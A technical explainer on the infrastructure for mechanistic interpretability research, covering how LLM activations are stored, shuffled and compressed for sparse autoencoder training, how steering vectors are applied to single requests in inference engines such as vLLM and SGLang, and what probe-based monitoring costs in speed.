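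The writer has to undo the engine's batching and restore each token's position in its text. For example, row 10 of a document's second 2,048-token chunk is position 2,058 in the document. The writer then labels each piece with a document ID, a token offset and a chunk number, so that later programs can join the pieces without SGLang-specific logic. Goodfire warns that some of SGLang's metadata fields, including `seq_lens`, have different meanings in prefill and decode, so code tested in one phase can mislabel tokens in the other.

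### Do the numbers add up?

According to the model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide. At two bytes each, that is 14,336 bytes per token, or 43 TB for 3 billion tokens. Goodfire reports about 33 TB on disk, so compression reduced each 16-bit number to about 12.3 bits on average. Goodfire doesn't name its method, but lossless compression could plausibly achieve this. If the numbers are in bfloat16, eight of the 16 bits record the order of magnitude. Most activations fall within a narrow range of magnitudes, which makes those bits easy to compress.

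The reported speed is also consistent with the run time. Each machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines needed just under six hours, or 476 GPU-hours. At 100 tokens per second, the job would take 347 days, slightly less than the "over a year" given in Goodfire's post. The post also estimates that a more naive method would need close to a week on the same ten machines, which implies about 500 tokens per second on each, or one twenty-eighth of Goodfire's speed. Neither comparison uses the same engine with capture switched off, so they don't show how much the capture code slows SGLang.

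The six hours also exclude time spent generating text. For an SAE meant to explain a model's reasoning, the most relevant texts are the model's own answers, which the engine has to generate first.

Capturing one layer uses a small part of the available bandwidth. Capturing all 61 layers would produce 12 GB per second on each machine and 2.6 PB in total before compression. The link to the CPU could carry that, but few disk systems could store it fast enough from ten machines at once.

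### Recompute, buffer or store?

Goodfire stored its activations before training an SAE on them. A team can also train the SAE on each batch of activations as soon as the model produces it. This needs no disk space, but consecutive activations come from the same few documents, which makes training unstable.

A rolling buffer reduces this problem. The model fills a large block of memory with activations, the trainer draws random batches from it, and new activations replace the used ones. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a buffer holding activations for a million tokens, which gave a reasonably even mixture. For Llama-3.1-8B, this takes about 8 GB per layer. The researchers also trained the SAEs for every layer at once, so one forward pass supplied activations for all of them.

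Storing everything costs disk space and saves computation each time the team reuses the data. Let *N* be the number of tokens in a training run, *m* the number of separate runs, C_gen the cost of generating one activation and C_SAE the cost of training the SAE on it. The two totals are:

recomputing: m · N · (C_gen + C_SAE)

storing: N · C_gen + m · N · C_SAE + cost of disks and reading

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) stored all the activations they used, about 20 PiB (22.5 PB). They trained more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 billion tokens took about 100 TiB at each site. This matches the expected size, since each token's activation has 3,584 numbers at four bytes each, or 14,336 bytes.

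In their calculations, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They add that this result depends on the model and infrastructure, so it doesn't apply to every team. If a GPU-hour costs $2.50 and a terabyte of cloud storage costs $20 a month, Goodfire's run would cost about $1,200 to repeat, and its 33 TB would cost $660 a month to keep. Ten days of storage would cost less than a fifth as much as a repeat run, but 100 days would cost nearly twice as much. A company with its own hard drives would pay much less for storage.

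Storing activations also makes more sense for larger models. The compute needed to generate an activation grows with the number of weights the model uses, whereas the space needed to store it grows only with the width of the residual stream. Larger models usually have many more weights for each number in the residual stream, so storing their activations saves more compute for the space used.

Stored data must also reach the trainer quickly. When training an SAE with 131,000 features, Lieberum and colleagues' trainer processed a batch of 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds, or 91,000 vectors (1.3 GB) per second. They needed several copies of each SAE with different levels of sparsity, and reading the data separately for each copy would have multiplied the disk reads. So they put data servers between the disks and the trainers. Each server reads one part of the dataset into a buffer, and several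 trainers take batches from it, so one read from disk serves them all. A trainer that falls behind can collect the batches it missed when the server goes through the dataset again. As a result, the trainers don't all get the same data in the same order, which the team accepted for the sake of speed.

Recomputing at that rate would be expensive for a very large model. One of Goodfire's eight-GPU machines produces 14,000 vectors per second. Even if Kimi K2's wider vectors halved the trainer's speed, three such machines would have to run continuously to supply the trainer.

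| Design | Main cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and use at once | A forward pass for every training token | The test is short and the order of the data matters little |
| Rolling buffer | The same, plus memory for the buffer | The team knows its settings in advance and can train all its SAEs together |
| Store everything | Disks and fast reading | The team will train on the same layer many times, or the model is very large |

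Published advice differs somewhat on whether to store activations or compute them as needed. Lieberum and colleagues favor storing them because they can then change one setting and retrain whenever they want. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a library for training cross-layer transcoders, recommend computing activations as needed during quick experiments with architectures and settings. The advice probably differs because of scale. In a short test, writing a cache may take more time than it saves, while over a series of full-length runs it saves several times as much time as it took to write. Draye and colleagues also point out that many machines can generate parts of a cache independently, which reduces the initial delay.

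Google DeepMind (2025) says it stored about 110 PB of data for Gemma Scope 2, nearly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope. The new suite covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes dictionaries that read several layers together, and their training batches grow in proportion to the number of layers (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025).

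### Replaying a smaller set

Some of this storage may be unnecessary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for one epoch (a single pass through the data). In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested whether SAEs could instead be trained with many passes through a smaller dataset.

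One experiment used 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), all trained on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and varied the number of distinct activations while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, rose quickly as the stored set grew, then levelled off. The table shows the smallest tested set that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance, for training runs of 1.28 billion tokens.

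| SAE features | Activations needed | Passes through the set | Disk space | Best explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 0.16 TB | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 0.33 TB | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 0.66 TB | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 1.31 TB | 0.720 |

Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 10.5 TB, so the saving ranges from 8 to 64 times. To describe the value of repetition, Koriagin and colleagues use an effective number of activations:

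N_eff = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

*U* is the number of different activations, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repeats become less useful. For the smallest SAE, the fit implies an R* of about 24, if SAE width is counted in thousands. Going through 20 million activations 64 times is then equivalent to going through about 465 million different activations once. For the largest SAE, R* is about 8, so repeats become less useful sooner.

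Computation falls less than storage does, because the SAE still trains on 1.28 billion vectors. Running Llama-3.1-8B up to the chosen layer takes about 7 billion operations per token, and training the 32,000-feature SAE takes about 1.6 billion. Making 32 passes through the stored set cuts total computation by a factor of nearly five. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

Storing fewer unique activations makes it more likely that rare features are missed. A feature that occurs with probability *p* at each token is missing from a set of *U* independent activations with probability (1 − p)^U. If a feature appears once in 10 million tokens, a set of 20 million has a 14% chance of missing it, and replaying the set cannot recover it. Explained variance would barely change, because such a rare feature contributes almost nothing to the average reconstruction. A team looking for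 rare behaviour, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, should store more activations than the table suggests or deliberately add relevant texts.

Koriagin and colleagues also ran each setting only once. Halving the permitted loss in explained variance doubled the number of activations required in most of their comparisons, and mathematical text needed twice as many activations as Python code. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", meaning that two SAEs can score equally well and still contain different features.

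At the largest budget, the number of different activations an SAE needed grew in proportion to its number of features. If that continued, an SAE with a million features would need about 1.3 billion, and Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, with 34 million features, about 41 billion. These extrapolations go far beyond the tested range, but they suggest that replay saves the most for small SAEs trained for a long time.

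Token subsampling also saves space. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* describes experiments that kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each refill of a rolling buffer. This reduces storage and SAE training, but not the number of forward passes, because the model still has to process every token. Keeping every tenth activation from 200 million tokens takes the same space as keeping all of them from 20 million, but draws on ten times as much text. Neighbouring activations are similar, so the wider sample should contain more variety.

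### Why and how to shuffle

SAE trainers update the weights after each batch, often of 4,096 activations. If the activations arrive in reading order and documents average 1,000 tokens, each batch covers about four documents, so the SAE adjusts to those few documents, then to the next few. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) explains that shuffling prevents SAEs from learning false patterns that depend on the order of the data.

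A hard drive takes around 10 milliseconds to find each stored vector, so reading 3 billion of them in random order would take a single drive almost a year. Software therefore shuffles the files first, then reads them from start to finish during training.

Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations only within groups of about a million, and McDougall and colleagues kept this method. If documents are 1,000 tokens long, each group mixes about 1,000 documents, and a batch contains roughly four tokens from each. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that a perfect shuffle would make little difference but did not test this. Shuffling within groups can't mix code and novels if all the code is at the beginning of the dataset and all the novels are at the end. Shuffling the documents before running the model solves this problem with very little extra work, because the text takes up little space.

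Anthropic shuffled its whole dataset of activations. Its first method split the work into *K* jobs, each of which had to read all the data to find and write its 1/*K* of the shuffled result. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper on a one-layer model, the team had 100 billion activations of 1 KB each, or 100 TB, and shuffling took days. If each job had room for 100 GB of output, the shuffle would have needed 1,000 jobs, which would have read 100 PB in total.

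The replacement works in several passes:

1. Each of *N* jobs reads a different 1/N of the data, shuffles it in memory and deals it out into *K* files of equal size.
2. The first files from all the jobs together form the first 1/K of the final order. The second files form the next part, and so on.
3. If one of these parts fits in memory, a job loads it and shuffles it. If not, the software repeats the first two steps on that part.

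In Anthropic's example, a job can hold 100 GB and writes 100 files of 1 GB. One pass can shuffle 100 GB, two can shuffle 10 TB and three can shuffle 1 PB, so Anthropic's 100 TB takes three passes. Each pass reads and writes the data once, so the jobs read 300 TB in total instead of 100 PB. Goodfire's 33 TB would also take three passes, or two if each job wrote 400 smaller files.

### Precision and compression

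Gemma Scope's activations took up 20 PiB partly because Lieberum and colleagues stored them as 32-bit numbers. Storing them as 16-bit numbers would have halved the space. They found that running both the model and a trained SAE in 16-bit precision made a negligible difference to the results, but this doesn't prove that training on 16-bit activations would have worked as well.

Draye and colleagues reduced activations to 8 bits. Their library divides each layer's activations by a single scale factor and rounds the results to whole numbers. Combined with zstd, a general-purpose compression program, this made files up to 3.6 times smaller, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. The loss is only about 1.6% of the vectors' squared length if that error is relative to their length, but much more serious if it is relative to their squared length.

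A single scale factor is vulnerable to outliers. If the largest value in a layer is 1,270, adjacent 8-bit values are 10 units apart, and every activation between −5 and 5 rounds to zero. Separate factors for each token or coordinate would reduce this error and take up little space. A team can test the effect of compression by training one small SAE on the original activations and another on the compressed ones.

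Draye and colleagues report that compression cut the cache for Llama-3.2-1B from about 20 TB to around 4 TB for 300 million tokens. These figures are approximate at best. A 3.6-fold reduction would leave 5.6 TB, and storing the inputs and outputs of all 16 MLPs in 16-bit precision should take 39 TB, not 20. It is safer to calculate the disk space for a similar run from the number of tensors, their width and the bytes per number.

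### File layout and records

Lieberum and colleagues stored activations as raw bytes in files of 10 to 20 GiB. A 15 GiB file holds about 1.1 million vectors, so the whole collection needed about 1.4 million files. Storing one file per document would have required many millions more, and opening them would have taken much of the reading time. Every vector in a raw file has the same length, so software can find vector number *i* by multiplying *i* by that length.

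Compressed vectors vary in length, so a program can't calculate where a given vector starts in the file. Draye and colleagues divide the data into fixed-size chunks, compress each one separately and store its scale factors with it. A program can then unpack one chunk without unpacking the rest. Their library also offers LZ4, which compresses less than zstd but writes faster. Zstd is often still the better choice, because a team writes a cache once and may read it many times.

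An SAE for one layer needs only that layer's activations, so storing each layer in a separate file avoids reading data from the other layers. A cross-layer transcoder needs activations from all the layers for the same token, so if the layers are in separate files, the software must shuffle them all in the same order.

To reuse stored activations, researchers need to know which token each vector belongs to. A token ID, a document ID and a position take about 16 bytes per vector, or 48 GB for Goodfire's 3 billion tokens. That is 0.15% of the space the activations take, so there is little reason to leave them out. If a team saves the text and the settings, it can delete the activations and regenerate them later.

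The settings include the exact model version, tokenizer, layer, point within the layer, number format and software versions. The code released with *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) pins the revision of every model, SAE, tokenizer, dataset and library in the experiments.

The record should also include which tokens were excluded. Lieberum and colleagues dropped padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* dropped the first position of every sequence, because a token there can attend only to itself. A sequence of 2,048 tokens therefore gave 2,047 activations, and someone who didn't know this would match every activation to the wrong token.

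The same researchers calculated the activations' average and scale from a separate sample of about a million. Trainers use such values to bring activations from different layers to a similar size. Saving the original vectors, with these values in a separate file, lets other teams choose their own normalization method.

Shuffled files make it hard to see an activation in context. To show what a feature responds to, Anthropic finds the tokens that activate it most in a set of 100 million, then calculates how strongly it responds to the surrounding words. The strongest examples are scattered across the dataset, and in Anthropic's first version, jobs could not efficiently read only the parts they needed. The team added a step that reads the data in order and copies the activations needed for each group of features into a separate file. A laboratory that plans both to train SAEs and to inspect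 their features should therefore keep some activations in their original order.

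## How is a steering vector applied to one request in the middle of a forward pass?

Steering changes the model's computation, so if the software applies the vector to the wrong rows, it alters another user's text, and part of the change stays in the KV cache after steering stops. The same mistake when copying activations out of an engine spoils only the researcher's data, because copying doesn't change the model's output.

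### The addition and its variants

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built a steering framework on vLLM called EasySteer, define the simplest operation as:

h′ = h + α v

Here *h* is one token's activation at one layer, *v* is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept. The vector can be the difference between two average activations, a vector learned through training, or an SAE feature's decoder direction.

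Addition changes every token's activation by the same amount, while other operations change it by an amount that depends on its current value. Let v̂ be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and let p = v̂ · h be the projection, which measures how far the activation h already points along v̂. The last two columns show what happens to two tokens, one starting at p = 3 and the other at p = 12.

| Operation | Formula | From 3 | From 12 |
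|---|---|---|---|
| Add with α = 5 | h + 5v̂ | 8 | 17 |
| Remove the direction | h − p v̂ | 0 | 0 |
| Cap the projection at 8 | h − max(0, p − 8) v̂ | 3 | 8 |
| Clamp an SAE feature to 10 | h + (10 − f) d | about 10 | about 10 |

In the last row, *f* is the feature's current value and *d* is the direction along which the SAE writes it. Adding only the difference keeps the part of *h* that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which would be lost if an edited reconstruction replaced *h*. The result is approximate because an SAE reads a feature along one direction and writes it along another. Computing *f* takes one dot product for a simple SAE, but if the SAE keeps only the strongest features at each token, the software has to compute every feature to find out whether this one is active.

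Some trained methods replace the vector with a small function of the activation. One, LoReFT, changes the activation only within a learned subspace of a few dimensions. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised accuracy from 27% to 33% on a set of questions that invite false answers, but the fluency score fell from 3.9 to 3.1.

Conditional steering applies an operation only when a test succeeds. The refusal example from *OrigaMI* compares the cosine similarity with a threshold at layer 12 and, if the test succeeds, adds the refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues) also decides first whether to steer, so that requests that need no correction keep their normal answers.

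The test can take far more compute than adding the vector. In *Base Models Know How to Reason* (2025), a base model generates the text while a classifier uses the activations of a second model, which was trained to reason, to choose a vector for each token. Both models therefore have to process the whole text. The test can also happen too late. If the engine splits a long prompt into chunks, a test on the prompt's last token can't steer the earlier chunks, because their keys and values are already in the cache.

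### Layer, position and phase

A steering request needs at least a vector, a layer, a strength and a set of token positions. In *vLLM-lens*, the corresponding fields are `activations`, `layer_indices`, `scale` and `position_indices`.

The layer number alone doesn't specify where to add the vector. A vector added to the residual stream reaches every later block, but one added to the normalised copy of the stream reaches only the block that reads that copy. Desai and colleagues describe their injection point both as "post-LayerNorm" and as the attention output, which are different tensors in Llama. Anyone repeating their experiment would have to check the code to see which one they used.

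It is easy to steer the wrong position by one token. The model predicts each token from the activation at the token before it, so the first token of the answer comes from the last token of the prompt, which the engine processes during prefill. Software that steers only during decode leaves the first token of the answer unsteered. This can matter a lot for refusals, which often begin at that token.

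Token indices also change meaning between prefill and decode. *Source code for steering_vectors.steering_vector*, from the open-source PyTorch library steering-vectors, defines a function that accepts a list of token indices or a minimum index. During decode with a KV cache, each pass contains one token per prompt, and that token's index in the tensor is 0 however long the text is. An engine that splits prompts into chunks has to convert a token's position in the document to a row in the current chunk.

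Evicting a request can cause part of its answer to go unsteered. When the engine recomputes the request, it processes the prompt and the answer generated so far together, as prefill. A tool that steers only during decoding would treat that part of the answer as prompt and skip it. To avoid this, the tool can store the position where the answer starts and steer from there.

### Too weak or too strong

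The effect of α depends on the length of the activation *h*, because the next block normalises *h* + αv̂ before using it. If *h* has length 10 and v̂ is at right angles to it, the share of the normalised vector that still comes from *h* is 10 / √(100 + α²).

| α | Length of h′ | Change of direction | Strength of the original content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.01 | 3° | 99.9% |
| 5 | 11.2 | 27° | 89% |
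| 50 | 51 | 79° | 20% |

At a setting of 0.5, the next block's input is almost unchanged. At 50, the input is mostly the steering vector, and the information about the text falls to a fifth of its usual strength. At the middle setting, the input contains a substantial amount of both, but whether this produces the intended behaviour depends on the vector and the model.

Steering too strongly can produce fluent text that lacks the target behaviour. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes steering DeepSeek's R1 with SAE features, including one for answering quickly. As the strength rose, the target behaviour appeared, then disappeared, and then the text became incoherent. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that the model detects the disturbance and corrects for it. A researcher who tests only one high value could therefore see a fluent, ordinary answer and conclude that the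 feature does nothing.

The residual stream usually grows longer from layer to layer, because every block adds to it, so a strength that works at layer 20 may be excessive at layer 5. One solution is to set the strength relative to the activation:

h′ = h + c ‖h‖ v̂

With c = 0.5, this gives the middle row of the table at any layer. The `norm_match` option in vLLM-Lens does this. In many models, the residual vector of a text's first token is far longer than the others, so a fixed α barely changes it, while a relative α makes a very large change at a position that most attention heads rely on. Desai and colleagues instead limit the size of the change and scale it separately for each layer.

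### One request in a mixed batch

The row boundaries that let a hook sort captured activations also let it steer a single request. In the earlier example, requests A, B and C share a tensor with ten rows, and C has rows 6 to 9. This hook steers only the requests listed in `steering`, which holds αv for each:

```python
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    mlp_out, residual = output
    for i, req in enumerate(req_ids):
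        if req in steering:
            start, end = query_start_loc[i], query_start_loc[i + 1]
            mlp_out[start:end] += steering[req]
    return mlp_out, residual
```

On the next pass, C contributes one row in a different place, so the hook has to look up the boundaries again. vLLM's Llama layers return the residual stream as two parts that must be summed, so the hook must add the vector to only one of them. Adding it to both would double the strength. To remove or cap a direction, the hook must first sum the two parts, then compute the projection from the result.

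With tensor parallelism, capturing activations requires only one GPU's copy of the residual stream, but steering must change every copy. If only one of four GPUs adds the vector, its 8 attention heads in the next layer use the steered activation, while the other 24 use the original. The model combines their outputs without raising an error. If all four GPUs add the vector before the all-reduce, the sum includes it four times, so the activation shifts by 4αv instead of αv. vLLM-Lens applies the same change on every GPU in the tensor-parallel group after the all-reduce.

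### Steering stays in the KV cache

The next token starts from its own embedding and doesn't receive the steered activation directly, but it attends to the keys and values computed from it. If the software adds a vector after layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, counting from 0, layers 17 to 31 compute their keys and values from a changed residual stream. Those 15 layers, out of 32, account for 60 KB of the 128 KB of keys and values stored for each steered token.

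If a researcher steers the first 50 tokens of an answer and then stops, token 51 gets no added vector, but in those 15 layers it still attends to the keys and values of the 50 steered tokens. It also follows text that the model wrote under steering. Both can keep the steered behaviour going.

A second run can separate the effect of the generated text from that of the cached keys and values. The researcher processes the prompt and the 50 tokens in a new, unsteered pass with an empty cache. If the behaviour continues as strongly as before, the text is enough to explain it. If it weakens, the cached keys and values carried part of the effect. The same difference can arise by accident when an engine evicts a conversation's cache from memory between two messages and later rebuilds it without the vector.

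If steering starts partway through a request, earlier tokens keep their unsteered keys and values, and the model still attends to them. To steer the earlier tokens too, the software has to discard the cache and process the text again with steering on.

### Steered values can reach other users

The prefix cache can carry these values to another request. Suppose two requests start with the same 100-token system prompt, and only the first is steered, at every position. vLLM stores the first request's keys and values for the first 96 tokens in six blocks. The second request's tokens produce the same hashes, so vLLM reuses those blocks, and the unsteered request uses steered keys and values. If the unsteered request runs first, the steered request receives unsteered blocks, and the hook never runs on those 96 tokens.

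Neither case raises an error, and both depend on which request arrived first. Experiments that compare steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts are especially at risk, because their requests share prefixes that the cache reuses. The baseline will probably include some steering, which makes the measured effect too small.

Turning off prefix caching is the safest remedy. The cache salt described earlier costs less, provided that it identifies the intervention:

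```python
settings = (vector_id, layers, strength, positions, method)
salt = hashlib.sha256(repr(settings).encode()).hexdigest()
llm.generate({"prompt": text, "cache_salt": salt}, params)
```

`vector_id` has to change whenever the vector's contents do. Requests with identical steering can then share blocks, while unsteered requests use separate ones. If a researcher tests ten strengths on 1,000 prompts, the engine computes the six shared blocks ten times instead of 10,000 times. The keys and values of the layers up to 16 are the same with and without steering, so in principle the engine could share those too, but vLLM gives each block a single hash that covers all layers.

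A cache salt that describes fixed settings fails when someone changes the steering strength during an answer, because the cached blocks then come from several settings. That conversation needs its own salt, and a new one if a later message must start from a clean cache. An operator who switches an intervention on or off for the whole server should clear the prefix cache at the same time.

Tools leave much of the work of keeping steering and prefix caching compatible to the user. *OrigaMI* can switch interventions on and off for each request, but it lists different interventions on requests that share a cached prefix as a limitation. The package description of vLLM-Lens doesn't mention the prefix cache. EasySteer's sample code leaves prefix caching on, which is vLLM's default. The sample steers only generated tokens, so the prompt's cached blocks are unaffected, but a follow-up message that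 contains the steered answer can still match the blocks cached for that answer. IBM's *vLLM Hook*, another plugin with a steering component, needs the same check before it is used to run steered and unsteered requests on one server.

### How EasySteer works

EasySteer adds steering to vLLM without changing the code for each model. It keeps a list of layer class names. When vLLM loads a model, EasySteer finds the layers whose classes are on the list and wraps each one. After a layer runs, the wrapper extracts the activation from the layer's output, applies the steering and returns the result in the output's original format. A new architecture may need only a new entry in the list. For mixture-of-experts models, EasySteer can also change the scores that decide which experts process a token.

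To select which tokens to steer, the wrapper needs information that a layer doesn't normally have. Xu and colleagues added each request's phase and tokens to vLLM's record of the current pass. A user can then set a trigger for steering, such as a position, phase or particular token.

EasySteer's main example uses SEAL, a method that shortens the reasoning of models that overthink. Whenever the model has just generated a blank line, which usually separates two reasoning steps, EasySteer adds steering vectors at layer 20. The vector for carrying out the calculation has a strength of 0.5, and the vectors for reflecting and for changing approach each have a strength of −0.5.

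| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K (school maths) | 79.6% → 82.3% | 2,435 → 1,460 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH500 (harder) | 70.8% → 78.4% | 3,966 → 3,075 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 90.3% → 88.5% | 793 → 688 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 86.6% → 88.2% | 3,097 → 2,577 |

The 40% reduction that Xu and colleagues highlight comes from the first row. The reduction was much smaller for the larger model, which also lost accuracy on the easier test.

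When several vectors apply to the same token, the user chooses a conflict rule. EasySteer can add all the changes together, apply only the one with the highest priority, or apply them in sequence. Order doesn't affect plain additions, so SEAL's three vectors would give the same result in any order. It matters when one operation depends on the activation. For example, if a token's activation has a projection of 3 along a direction, adding 5 and then removing the direction leaves 0, while removing it first and then adding 5 leaves 5.

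### What EasySteer's speed test measured

Xu and colleagues tested speed on one NVIDIA A6000 GPU, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the table above and a set of maths problems. They steered every generated token with vectors of zeros, so that the software ran every steering computation but the answers stayed the same length and the times were comparable. They also tested pyreft and repeng, two steering libraries based on Hugging Face Transformers. The table gives tokens per second for answers of up to 128 tokens (short) and up to 2,048 tokens (long).

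| Setting | One request, short | One request, long | Batch, short | Batch, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| EasySteer, one layer | 60.6 | 58.6 | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| EasySteer, all 28 layers | 53.3 | 56.8 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| EasySteer, three vectors, all layers | 44.4 | 52.3 | 8,307 | 6,854 |
| pyreft, all layers | 27.8 | 27.9 | 1,454 | 653 |
| repeng, all layers | 33.7 | 34.7 | 639 | 317 |

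On long batches, EasySteer ran at 94% of vLLM's unsteered speed while steering all the layers, which made it 11 times as fast as pyreft and 22 times as fast as repeng. Nearly all of this lead comes from vLLM, which without steering was 12 times as fast as pyreft and 24 times as fast as repeng. vLLM uses continuous batching, whereas the other two libraries ran fixed batches, in which finished answers wait for the longest one. With a single request, EasySteer was only about twice as fast as pyreft.

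Steering also slows single requests more than batches. Three vectors on a short answer cut the speed to about two-thirds of baseline, while Xu and colleagues report 81% to 91% of baseline throughput for batches. A GPU can add a vector of 1,536 numbers very quickly, so most of the delay probably comes from the Python code around the addition. In a large batch, that delay is spread over many tokens.

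The baseline also needs checking, because it may have run without CUDA graphs. Xu and colleagues don't say whether it used them, but their sample code sets `enforce_eager=True`, which turns them off. The speed of a single request also suggests they were off. The model's weights take up about 3 GB, and an A6000 can read 768 GB per second, so loading them for one token takes about 4 milliseconds. The baseline took nearly 15 milliseconds per token. A gap that large is typical of a small model in eager mode, where the GPU is idle much of the time while Python prepares the next operation.

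If so, the 6% loss compares steering with an engine that was already running without one of its main optimisations. *OrigaMI* compared steering with ordinary vLLM using CUDA graphs, on Llama-3.1-8B with A100 GPUs. Four steering methods on EasySteer in eager mode had 56% to 82% lower throughput. These figures come from the developers of a rival system, and EasySteer has since gained a mode that keeps CUDA graphs for simple additions. But they are more useful than the 6% figure for deciding whether to add steering to a normal vLLM server.

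### Writing the vector into the weights

If a vector is the same for every token of every request, the engine doesn't need a hook at all. With *n* for the neurons and *W* for the MLP's narrowing matrix, steering after a layer of Llama-3.1-8B gives:

x_next = x_mid + W n + α v

The last term is a bias. Llama's narrowing matrices have none, so the researcher adds one and sets it to αv. This takes 4,096 additions per token in a model that does about 16 billion operations per token. CUDA graphs record the bias like any other operation, and the prefix cache stays consistent because the bias is the same for every request. But no request to that copy of the model can run without steering, and a second value of αv needs a second copy, which takes another 16 GB.

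A researcher can also remove a direction by changing the weights. Replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with (I − v̂v̂ᵀ)W deletes the part of its output that lies along v̂, so nothing in the model can write in that direction. Llama-3.1-8B has 65 such matrices: the embedding table, 32 attention output matrices and 32 MLP matrices. Caps, clamps and conditions can't be built into fixed weights this way, because the operation they apply depends on the activation.

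A LoRA adapter is a middle option between a hook and a permanent edit. It adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*, to a weight matrix. In the smallest case, *B* is a single column *b* and *A* is a single row *a*, so the adapter adds b(a · x) to the output for an input *x*. Like a steering vector, this changes the output along one direction, but the amount depends on the input. If some coordinate of *x* is nearly constant across tokens, *a* can select that coordinate, so that the adapter adds a nearly constant vector. For one of Llama's down-projection matrices, the adapter has 18,432 parameters, compared with 4,096 for a steering vector.

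Adapters are practical because engines already support them for individual requests. vLLM can apply different adapters to different rows of a batch, and it includes the adapter in the prefix-cache hash, which prevents the leak between steered and unsteered requests. A lasting change to style or behaviour may therefore be easier to serve as an adapter. A hook is more convenient when a researcher wants to change the steering strength from one token to the next or steer only certain positions.

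A request can also combine a LoRA adapter with steering. *vLLM-lens* includes an example of an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about an activation placed in its prompt. The request loads the oracle's LoRA adapter, then uses steering to insert the activation at one chosen token, scaled to match the norm of the activation already there.

Speed is rarely a reason to choose any of these over a prompt. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* estimates that a 400-token steering prompt adds 1.56% to the computation in a 512-token context and far less in longer ones. Its text and table give figures for the longest context that differ by a factor of more than 50, but both are well below 1%.

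### Live steering of Kimi K2

Goodfire has demonstrated steering on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. It trained an SAE on activations from the model, then used the SAE's features to change the model's chain of thought during generation. Goodfire says it built this on its modified version of SGLang, but does not describe the implementation.

In Latent Space's podcast interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Mark Bissell of Goodfire demonstrated steering on a copy of Kimi K2 that ran on eight H100 GPUs in the company's office. He connected a coding assistant on his laptop to the model and asked it to look for a bug in SGLang's code. While it was reasoning, he switched on feature 43205, which makes the model use Gen-Z slang. He expected a delay of about 15 seconds before the change took effect. The slang then appeared in both the reasoning and the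 answers, and the model could still call tools. Bissell mentioned other features that make the model more concise or change which programming language it uses.

Goodfire doesn't explain the delay. It could come from the demonstration software, which Bissell called hacky and fragile, or from the long unsteered context still in the model's KV cache. This context is especially persistent in coding assistants, because they usually resend the whole conversation after each tool call, and a prefix cache then returns the old keys and values.

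According to the interview's notes, the steering covered several layers, but neither account specifies which layers, how strong the steering was, or whether the operation was an addition or a clamp. Both also leave out whether other requests could run unsteered at the same time and how much the steering slowed the model. A single-user demonstration can use one setting for the whole server, which avoids most of the bookkeeping that per-request steering needs.

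The demonstration also shows a change of style, which is easy to produce and recognize. Goodfire hasn't published a test of whether steered Kimi K2 still finds as many bugs as the unsteered model. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, told Latent Space that steering in the company's first public interface had fallen short of prompting and fine-tuning, and that its researchers were working on stronger methods.

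## Can internal access keep the engine's speed optimisations?

Speed matters little in a demonstration on one office server, but when a company monitors live traffic, any overhead slows every request. According to *OrigaMI*, Google uses probes to detect misuse in its user-facing Gemini products, and Anthropic has evaluated cascades of classifiers on production traffic, with the more elaborate probes applied only to suspicious requests. A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 8,000 operations per token, which is negligible compared with the model's own computation. Nearly all the overhead of monitoring therefore comes from how the software reaches the activation, and ordinary hooks require turning off some of the engine's main optimisations.

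### What runs when the engine replays a CUDA graph

In eager mode, Python goes through the model's code on every pass and launches each GPU operation, or kernel, separately. CUDA graphs avoid this repeated work. As *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes, the engine runs the forward pass once at startup in a capture mode, while CUDA, NVIDIA's software layer for its GPUs, records every kernel launch, its arguments and the dependencies between kernels. On later passes, the engine skips the Python code and launches the whole recorded sequence as one unit.

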